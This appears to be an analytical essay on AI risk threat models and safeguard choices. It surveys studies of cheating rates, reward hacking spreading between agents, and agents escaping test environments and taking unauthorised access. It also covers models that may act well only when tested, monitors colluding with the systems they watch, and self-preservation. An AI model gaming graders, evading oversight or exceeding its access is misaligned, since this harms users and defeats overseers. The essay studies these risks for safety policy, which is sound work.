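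Researchers can also look for shared causes by comparing many models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours and found that a single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation. Models that did well on one behaviour mostly did well on the rest. Strategic deception was the behaviour most closely related to this factor.

Self-preservation was the exception. *Pressure Reveals Character* suggests that it may be unrelated to general alignment, or that better-behaved models may preserve themselves less. If it is unrelated, that is a problem for the view that power-seeking explains the general factor, because survival is one of the most basic means to power. If better-behaved models do preserve themselves less, then self-preservation goes together with other misconduct, as the power-seeking argument predicts. The sample of 24 models is too small to settle much.

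The general factor may also reflect how carefully each company trains its models. A careful company will probably reduce deception, flattery and cheating together, so its models would do better than a careless company's on tests of all three, even if each misbehaviour had a separate cause.

Misbehaviour can also spread after training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which used six leading models and could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. Of the agents that had once seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no earlier work to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents,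 the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the others.

This matters for portfolio arguments because failures with separate origins may not stay separate. If a company uses one team of agents to write code and another to review it, and both can read the same messages, cheating by the first team could make the second less reliable. That would be a common cause of failure, like the cables at Browns Ferry, except that it would develop while the system was running.

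### Failures in tests and everyday use

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had left their test environments and broken into other systems. According to Faisal, OpenAI's agents were looking for ways to fool a test's automatic scoring. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (2026) describes a British evaluation in which agents built on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online.

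These incidents resemble the classic power-seeking story more than the earlier experiments do, because the agents gained access that nobody had given them. In OpenAI's case, though, the access was a way to get a better score, which fits the narrow idea of instrumental convergence and reward hacking equally well. An agent that wanted power more generally would probably keep its access after the test and hide that it had done so. Investigators should therefore look at what agents do once they have what they need for the task.

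The most detailed collection of such cases is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It covers 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, mostly from METR's own tests and AI companies' published reports. In 25, the agent went beyond its task and took steps to conceal something. In five, it did something that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the record of what it had done. METR notes that companies may have missed worse incidents or kept them private.

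Everyday reports are much more varied. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts and uses a language model to sort them into overlapping categories. About 43% are about agents that did more than the user asked, 17% about destructive actions such as deleting files, 9% about flattery, 7% about unauthorised access and 6% about reward hacking. Fewer than 1% are about an agent that modified itself. Nearly 80% of the incidents caused little or no lasting damage, and 3.4% were severe.

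Nobody has verified these reports, and people can only report what they notice, so the collection is less likely to include an agent that quietly built up its own access than one that deleted somebody's photographs. Even so, the reported failures look much more like a mix of different problems than like the result of one tendency. As with workplace accidents, though, the common minor failures may have different causes from the rare serious ones.

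### What the spread in cheating rates means

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating if it breaks the rules or attacks something outside the test. Every model tried to cheat some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked the wrong system, and some probed the testing software for the answer. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

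One test was impossible to solve because of a mistake in its setup. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually used an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt set off an alarm but did no damage. The model had tried to gain access when something blocked its goal, as one would expect from the theory of instrumental convergence.

But AISI found no clear relationship between how capable models were and how much they cheated. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a similar result for safety tests in general. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero, and models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety.

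The security company Gray Swan published the widest comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Faisal describes one in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using. The table shows nine of the 20 models tested.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
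|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The exact order is uncertain, because the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the nearly 80-fold difference between the highest and lowest rates. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

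Models of similar ability cheat at different rates, so something besides instrumental reasoning must matter a great deal in how often agents cheat. AISI's explanation is that cheating depends on the details of training as well as on ability.

A defender of Omohundro's argument can answer that he always allowed for people counteracting the drives he described. Cheating is useful to every agent that wants a high score, every model AISI tested did some of it, and some companies have counteracted it better than others. This reply is fair, but it means that the behaviour depends on what developers do about it, even if the incentive is general. The low rates of cheating suggest that developers can do a lot. Anyone who predicts catastrophe from the incentive has to explain why training will stop counteracting it as models improve.

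One explanation is that training methods may change what models are like. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models behave in roughly human ways because they learned by imitating people. Newer models also train for long periods on problems that a computer can mark automatically, which rewards any method that works. As this second type of training grows, models could come to resemble the single-minded optimisers in the older arguments.

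Models also rank differently on different tests. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, although they cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. One measure of safety is therefore a poor predictor of another here, which fits separate causes better than a single one.

Even the lowest rate leaves some risk. If an agent has a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 tasks is about 55%. How much this matters depends on what the agent has access to when it cheats.

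Paul Christiano gave a much more alarming interpretation of this kind of behaviour in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported that he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This concern combines the two stories he told in 2019, one about measurable goals and the other about systems that seek influence.

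There is now plenty of evidence for the first half of his warning. Models learn to game their grading, and in some experiments those that do also start to misbehave in other ways. The evidence that this leads to attempts to take control is much weaker. It consists of a few incidents in which agents broke out of tests to get a better score, and low rates of power-seeking in realistic settings.

Christiano's argument also makes the low cheating rates harder to interpret. If training rewards models for passing tests, a model might learn to cheat less, or it might learn to recognise when somebody is checking. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a model could still recognise that an unfamiliar scenario is a test. Researchers could compare how often a model cheats in tests and on similar tasks in ordinary use, where it has no sign that anyone is evaluating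 it. If it cheated much more in ordinary use, the low test scores would support Christiano's worry rather than count against it.

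## Choosing safeguards when the threat model is in dispute

Companies and governments have to choose safeguards before anyone knows whether a model that rarely cheats in tests is safe or just recognises that it is being tested. The best choice depends on where the danger comes from. If one mechanism makes catastrophe the default outcome, stopping it matters more than almost anything else, whether developers solve the problem or governments halt the work. If catastrophe could come by many routes, completely blocking one leaves the others open, so it makes more sense to spread the effort and prepare for failures nobody predicted.

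### Halting development or building resilience

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with current methods, everyone will die. They conclude that governments should agree to a worldwide ban on developing more capable AI, monitor the advanced chips it requires, and enforce the ban on countries that refuse. If they are right about the mechanism, a halt in one country achieves little, because the outcome is the same whoever builds the system.

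In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They worry mainly about those who use it for their own ends, including terrorists, governments that undermine democracy, and companies whose ordinary pursuit of profit worsens inequality.

Some writers call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements soon effectively ruled out an impact. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement made now would reveal whether it will happen.

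Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage. They reject *nonproliferation*, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download. They also think the main defences should be outside the AI model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters and secure browsers protect people better than a model's refusals. Similarly, governments can make biological weapons harder to build by controlling the necessary materials.

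These defences could also stop a misaligned AI that attacked through the same channels. In one scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it more computing power. Laboratories might prevent this by screening orders for synthetic DNA. But resilience can't help anyone recover from an existential catastrophe, which is permanent by definition. Resilience helps against a vastly more capable AI only by blocking an early step in its attack.

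Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies would discover such a system long before they gave it that much power. A robot that stole paperclips because somebody told it to fetch them quickly would fail its first tests. This is a good answer to older stories about machines that take instructions too literally, but it is weaker against a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to also help detect it.

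A later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), argues that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls have had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions may therefore give defenders a few months to prepare, but if governments don't use that time, the damage will be greater when the restrictions fail.

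They also explain why governments have neglected resilience. It requires many agencies to pass laws, find money and work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This is also a problem for their own proposal, because better hospital security, DNA screening and early warning systems are not separate defences if they all need competent government. An incompetent government could fail at all of them together.

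### How large the mechanism's share has to be

Suppose a government can afford only one of two safeguards. The first is a programme to find and remove power-seeking in AI systems, which would cut the risk from power-seeking by 60% and all other AI risk by 5%. The second is general preparation for emergencies, which would cut every AI risk by 25%. If power-seeking accounts for a share *m* of the total risk, the first safeguard reduces the total by:

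0.60m + 0.05(1 − m) = 0.05 + 0.55m

This is greater than 0.25 only if m is greater than 0.20/0.55, or about 36%.

| Share of risk from power-seeking | Reduction from the first safeguard | Reduction from the second |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 25% |
| 32% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 54.5% | 25% |

The two middle rows use the 2020 survey of researchers, in which power-seeking received 32% of the probability, or 50% if Christiano's story about measurable goals is included. The choice of safeguard would therefore depend on whether that story counts as power-seeking.

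The best choice can also change after the government buys its first safeguard. If power-seeking starts with half the risk, the first safeguard reduces its share of the remaining risk to about 30%. If the government then faced the same choice again, it should choose general preparation. Even someone who thinks power-seeking is the largest danger may therefore have good reason to divide effort between the two kinds of safeguard.

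People who disagree about how much of the risk comes from power-seeking usually disagree about the total risk as well, and this favours the pessimists' remedy. For example, a pessimist might put the risk of catastrophe at 50% and attribute nine-tenths of it to power-seeking, while an optimist puts the risk at 2% and attributes one-fifth of it to power-seeking. An official who is 95% confident that the optimist is right should still expect about 60% of the risk to come from power-seeking, because the pessimist's estimate of the total is so much higher. The official should therefore choose the safeguard against power-seeking.

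Narayanan and Kapoor object to such calculations. There are no similar past cases to count and no precise model of how AI will develop, so they think the probabilities are only personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a strong objection to a ban based on the official's arithmetic, but a weaker one to a spending decision, because whoever buys general preparation instead of the first safeguard acts as if the share were below 36%, even without writing down a number.

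### Barak's five families of scenarios

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, starts from the outcome and works backwards. Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, imagines that the arrival of very capable AI has gone very badly for the United States or humanity, and asks what could have caused it. He describes five overlapping families of scenarios:

- **Catastrophic misuse:** people use AI for devastating cyberattacks or for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attacks.
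- **Loss of control:** misaligned AI disempowers people or harms them on a huge scale.
- **Concentration of power:** a small group takes control of a democracy, through extreme wealth or by using AI to make the government authoritarian.
- **Geopolitical shift:** authoritarian countries gain power over democratic ones.
- **"Hot mess":** many smaller problems combine, and nobody can name a single cause.

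Barak guesses that if things go badly, it will be through a "hot mess". Hägele and colleagues used the same phrase for a model whose errors are inconsistent, but Barak uses it to describe the whole world. He compares it to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that none of the countries involved had intended.

He sketches one way it could happen. People blame AI for heavy job losses and turn against it, which slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Then terrorists use AI in a serious but limited attack, and the American government panics and bars the public from new models. Only AI companies and the security services still have the best systems. China begins a secret programme of its own, and the two countries fear each other. Eventually one believes it has a temporary lead and strikes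 first.

The government's ban on public access is one of the steps towards disaster in this story. Someone working from a list of separate dangers might have recommended that ban as a safeguard against terrorism.

People usually give the catch-all category too little weight, and Barak's guess does the opposite. But his guess is hard to test, because he gives no numbers and almost any bad outcome will have several causes. His standard for "very badly" also includes outcomes well short of an existential catastrophe, such as the loss of democracy in one country. So even if a hot mess is the most likely way for things to go very badly, something else could be more likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

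He thinks a takeover by scheming AI is less likely, though he can't rule it out. Current models show what he calls *bounded misalignment*. They may cheat on a task or pursue it too eagerly, but their failures are related to the task, and they generally don't pretend to do it while secretly pursuing another goal. If this continues, developers can use AI systems to monitor each other, since a monitor with its own instructions has no reason to cover up for the system it watches. He warns that bounded misalignment could still be disastrous when AI systems help to build their successors, because each generation might be slightly worse aligned than the last.

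### When one safeguard makes another danger worse

Barak thinks the main conflict among safeguards is between *control*, such as limiting access to the best models, and *distribution*, or spreading access and information widely. In cybersecurity he favours distribution, because AI can find and fix software flaws cheaply and could give a small hospital the round-the-clock security it can't afford now. For biological weapons he accepts some restrictions, but mainly to buy time for virus detection, faster vaccines and DNA screening. To stop a few people from seizing power, he thinks the public, the press and the bodies that oversee governments need powerful AI too.

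Narayanan and Kapoor identify the same conflict from the opposing position. They favour open models but concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a similar conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse.

| Measure | Danger it may reduce | Danger it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Give only governments and trusted companies the best models | Terrorists get help with a biological weapon | A small group uses AI to seize power |
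| Let anyone download the best models | A small group has far better AI than everyone else | Nobody can recall a model that proves dangerous |
| Train AI to do what its users want | Misaligned AI takes over | A dictator has perfectly obedient staff |
| Train AI to resist abuses of power | A dictator has perfectly obedient staff | People lose some control over AI |

Barak rejects the last measure as a main defence. He wants AI systems to have good character, but not to leak secret documents because they have decided that a government is doing wrong. An AI inside a classified network would also know too little about the outside world to make that judgment. He would rather use AI to monitor officials, because it can read every document and people can erase its memory afterwards.

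These conflicts change the earlier calculation. Suppose the first safeguard still cuts the risk from power-seeking by 60% but concentrates access so much that it raises all other risk by 20%. It is better than general preparation only if power-seeking accounts for more than about 56% of the risk, and it is worse than doing nothing if that share is below 25%.

The choice of threat model can also change the value of alignment research. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligent AI would give people, whether or not it went out of control. There may be cheap technologies that could end humanity, which he calls "recipes for ruin", and very capable AI would find them sooner. An aligned model might refuse to help, but somebody could remove its safeguards. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of further training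 made an open model far more helpful with pandemic viruses. Nielsen concludes that much alignment work speeds up progress towards dangerous abilities without making the world less vulnerable to them.

Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions have usually dealt with the dangers of new technology as they appeared. He expects this to keep working in the short term, but fears that superintelligent AI could produce new dangers faster than institutions can respond.

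A pause in AI development may not avoid these conflicts, because it could reduce some dangers while increasing others. Barak points out that "pause" can mean stopping the training of larger models, some or all AI research, or the use of existing models. He is most convinced by the argument that a pause could let safety research catch up. But if companies could still sell their existing models, they might compete even harder for customers during the pause. Inspectors might also struggle to tell safety research from work on new abilities, and very intrusive inspections could concentrate power. He still thinks a verifiable pause should be among the options. Barak works for a company that sells AI, so his preference for wide access fits his employer's interests, although he says he speaks only for himself.

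### Safeguards that fail together

*Defence in depth* means using several safeguards so that one failure doesn't lead to disaster. It suits a dispute about threat models because nobody has to know in advance which safeguard will work. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that if ten alignment techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, it is still 10%.

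Even partial dependence between techniques removes most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose each of ten techniques has a 10% chance of failing, and half of each technique's failures come from a cause that disables all ten. Under the beta-factor method used by nuclear engineers, the chance that all ten fail is about 5%.

To see how much real techniques have in common, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

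1. Developers won't accept the cost, such as a less capable model.
2. AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
3. Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
4. AI systems collude with each other.
5. Training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave generally.
6. Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
7. Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

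| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers by written rules | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter internal patterns for ideas such as honesty | 2 |
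| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, then trains a better model on the results | 2 |

The first three techniques are the cheapest, and they share five failure conditions. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those five but are vulnerable to the first condition, because companies would have to accept less capable or more expensive systems. Competition therefore pushes companies towards safeguards that are likely to fail together. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop the expensive techniques. They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, since only the seventh condition affects both, though nobody knows whether the two would work together in a leading model.

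Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory. They chose the conditions themselves and did not estimate how likely each one is, so two techniques that share five unlikely conditions could be safer together than two that share one likely condition. They also mark iterated amplification as safe from faked good behaviour and collusion in their summary, but say in their discussion that it may be prone to both, which would raise its count from two to four.

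Monitoring, safety tests and government policy may be the best safeguards to add to training because they work so differently from it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model with the right goals, then use monitoring and limits on access to prevent harm if the training has failed.

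Whether those two lines of defence are independent depends on the threat model. If models misbehave for many unrelated reasons, an AI monitor will usually catch what another AI does wrong. If capable models tend to seek power, the monitor may have the same tendency and a reason to cooperate with the system it is watching. Bad training would then disable both lines. People most worried about a single mechanism should therefore put the least trust in a large stack of AI safeguards, and the most in layers that don't depend on any AI's motives, such as physical limits on what a system can reach.

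### What official and company lists cover

Governments and companies mostly work from lists of risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, which helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the European Union's AI Act. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The chapter lists power-seeking as one of several possible causes of loss of control.

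Bengio and colleagues list eight risks under three headings in their 2026 international report. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, while systemic risks cover lost jobs and threats to human autonomy. They use "systemic" for the societal effects of widespread AI use, whereas European law uses it for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The two lists therefore can't be matched by their headings.

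Google DeepMind's researchers name four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They concentrate on the first two because they expect ordinary testing to prevent most severe mistakes, and they think structural risks, which arise from how institutions and societies behave, are much harder for a developer to address.

The next table compares these lists with four failure stories: a takeover by misaligned AI, AI systems that pursue measurable goals until nobody can correct them, a dictatorship built on obedient AI, and an engineered pandemic.

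| Story | European Code | International report | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Loss of control | Loss of control | Misalignment |
| Measurement | No entry of its own | Partly, under human autonomy | Mostly structural, so outside the plan |
| Dictatorship | An example of a further risk to consider | No entry of its own | Partly, under misuse |
| Pandemic | First of the four risks | Biological and chemical risks | Misuse |

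All three lists cover takeover and pandemic well. A developer can test for these dangers by checking whether a model resists control or gives useful advice about viruses. The other two stories depend much more on what companies, voters and governments do with AI that works as intended, so tests of a model reveal less about them. DeepMind plans to limit misuse by keeping dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them, which doesn't help if those people run the company or the government. Bengio and colleagues write about human autonomy mostly in terms of individuals, such as people who trust AI advice too readily or grow lonely while using AI companions.

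A list of risks can also shrink for practical reasons. The first edition of the international report, in 2025, included bias, privacy, copyright and damage to the environment. The second left them out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI, so their absence doesn't mean anyone found them smaller.

The European Code does more than the other lists to address risks it may have omitted. Besides the four fixed risks, companies must search for others, starting from examples that include major accidents, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power. They should also consider whether one risk could set off another. However, each company decides which further risks its own model poses.

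Companies must decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, as well as each separate risk. The Code leaves it to them to explain how they decide. A company that checks only one risk at a time could approve a model whose total risk is well above its own limit. For example, if it judged that each of four independent risks had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and treated anything under 3% as acceptable, every risk would pass, but the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 8%.

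### Choosing before the dispute is settled

Some measures help under almost any threat model. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, whistleblower protections, rules that make companies report accidents, and more technical experts in government. Barak adds better alignment and laws against using AI for surveillance or to seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend safeguards that are hard to remove, limits on what even a misaligned system could do, and above all good governance. Bengio and colleagues support resilience because they expect other safeguards to fail sometimes.

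The harder decisions are about measures that help a great deal if one threat model is right and do harm if it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be useful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions were false. By that rule, a government would almost never choose a worldwide halt, even if the evidence for a single mechanism became quite strong, because a halt would do great harm if the mechanism is not real. The opposite rule, to guard against the worst scenario anyone can describe, would justify almost any restriction. Cappelen and colleagues describe a smaller conflict of the same kind, in which people who hope for a ban should use AI accidents to win support for it, while people who rely on oversight should try to prevent those accidents.

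Preparing a drastic measure without using it yet is one way to reduce the conflict. Barak supports research on verifying a pause. Dung and Mai want developers to keep other training methods in reserve in case models begin to seriously resist shutdown. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour open models for now, advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect.

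Preparation of this kind works only if people agree beforehand on what would make them act. A government could decide, for example, to limit the release of new models if investigators found agents that kept secret access to other systems after finishing their tasks, or AI monitors that covered up for the agents they were watching. Either finding would suggest a general drive for power. The government could also set a date for lifting the limits if further investigation found an ordinary cause.
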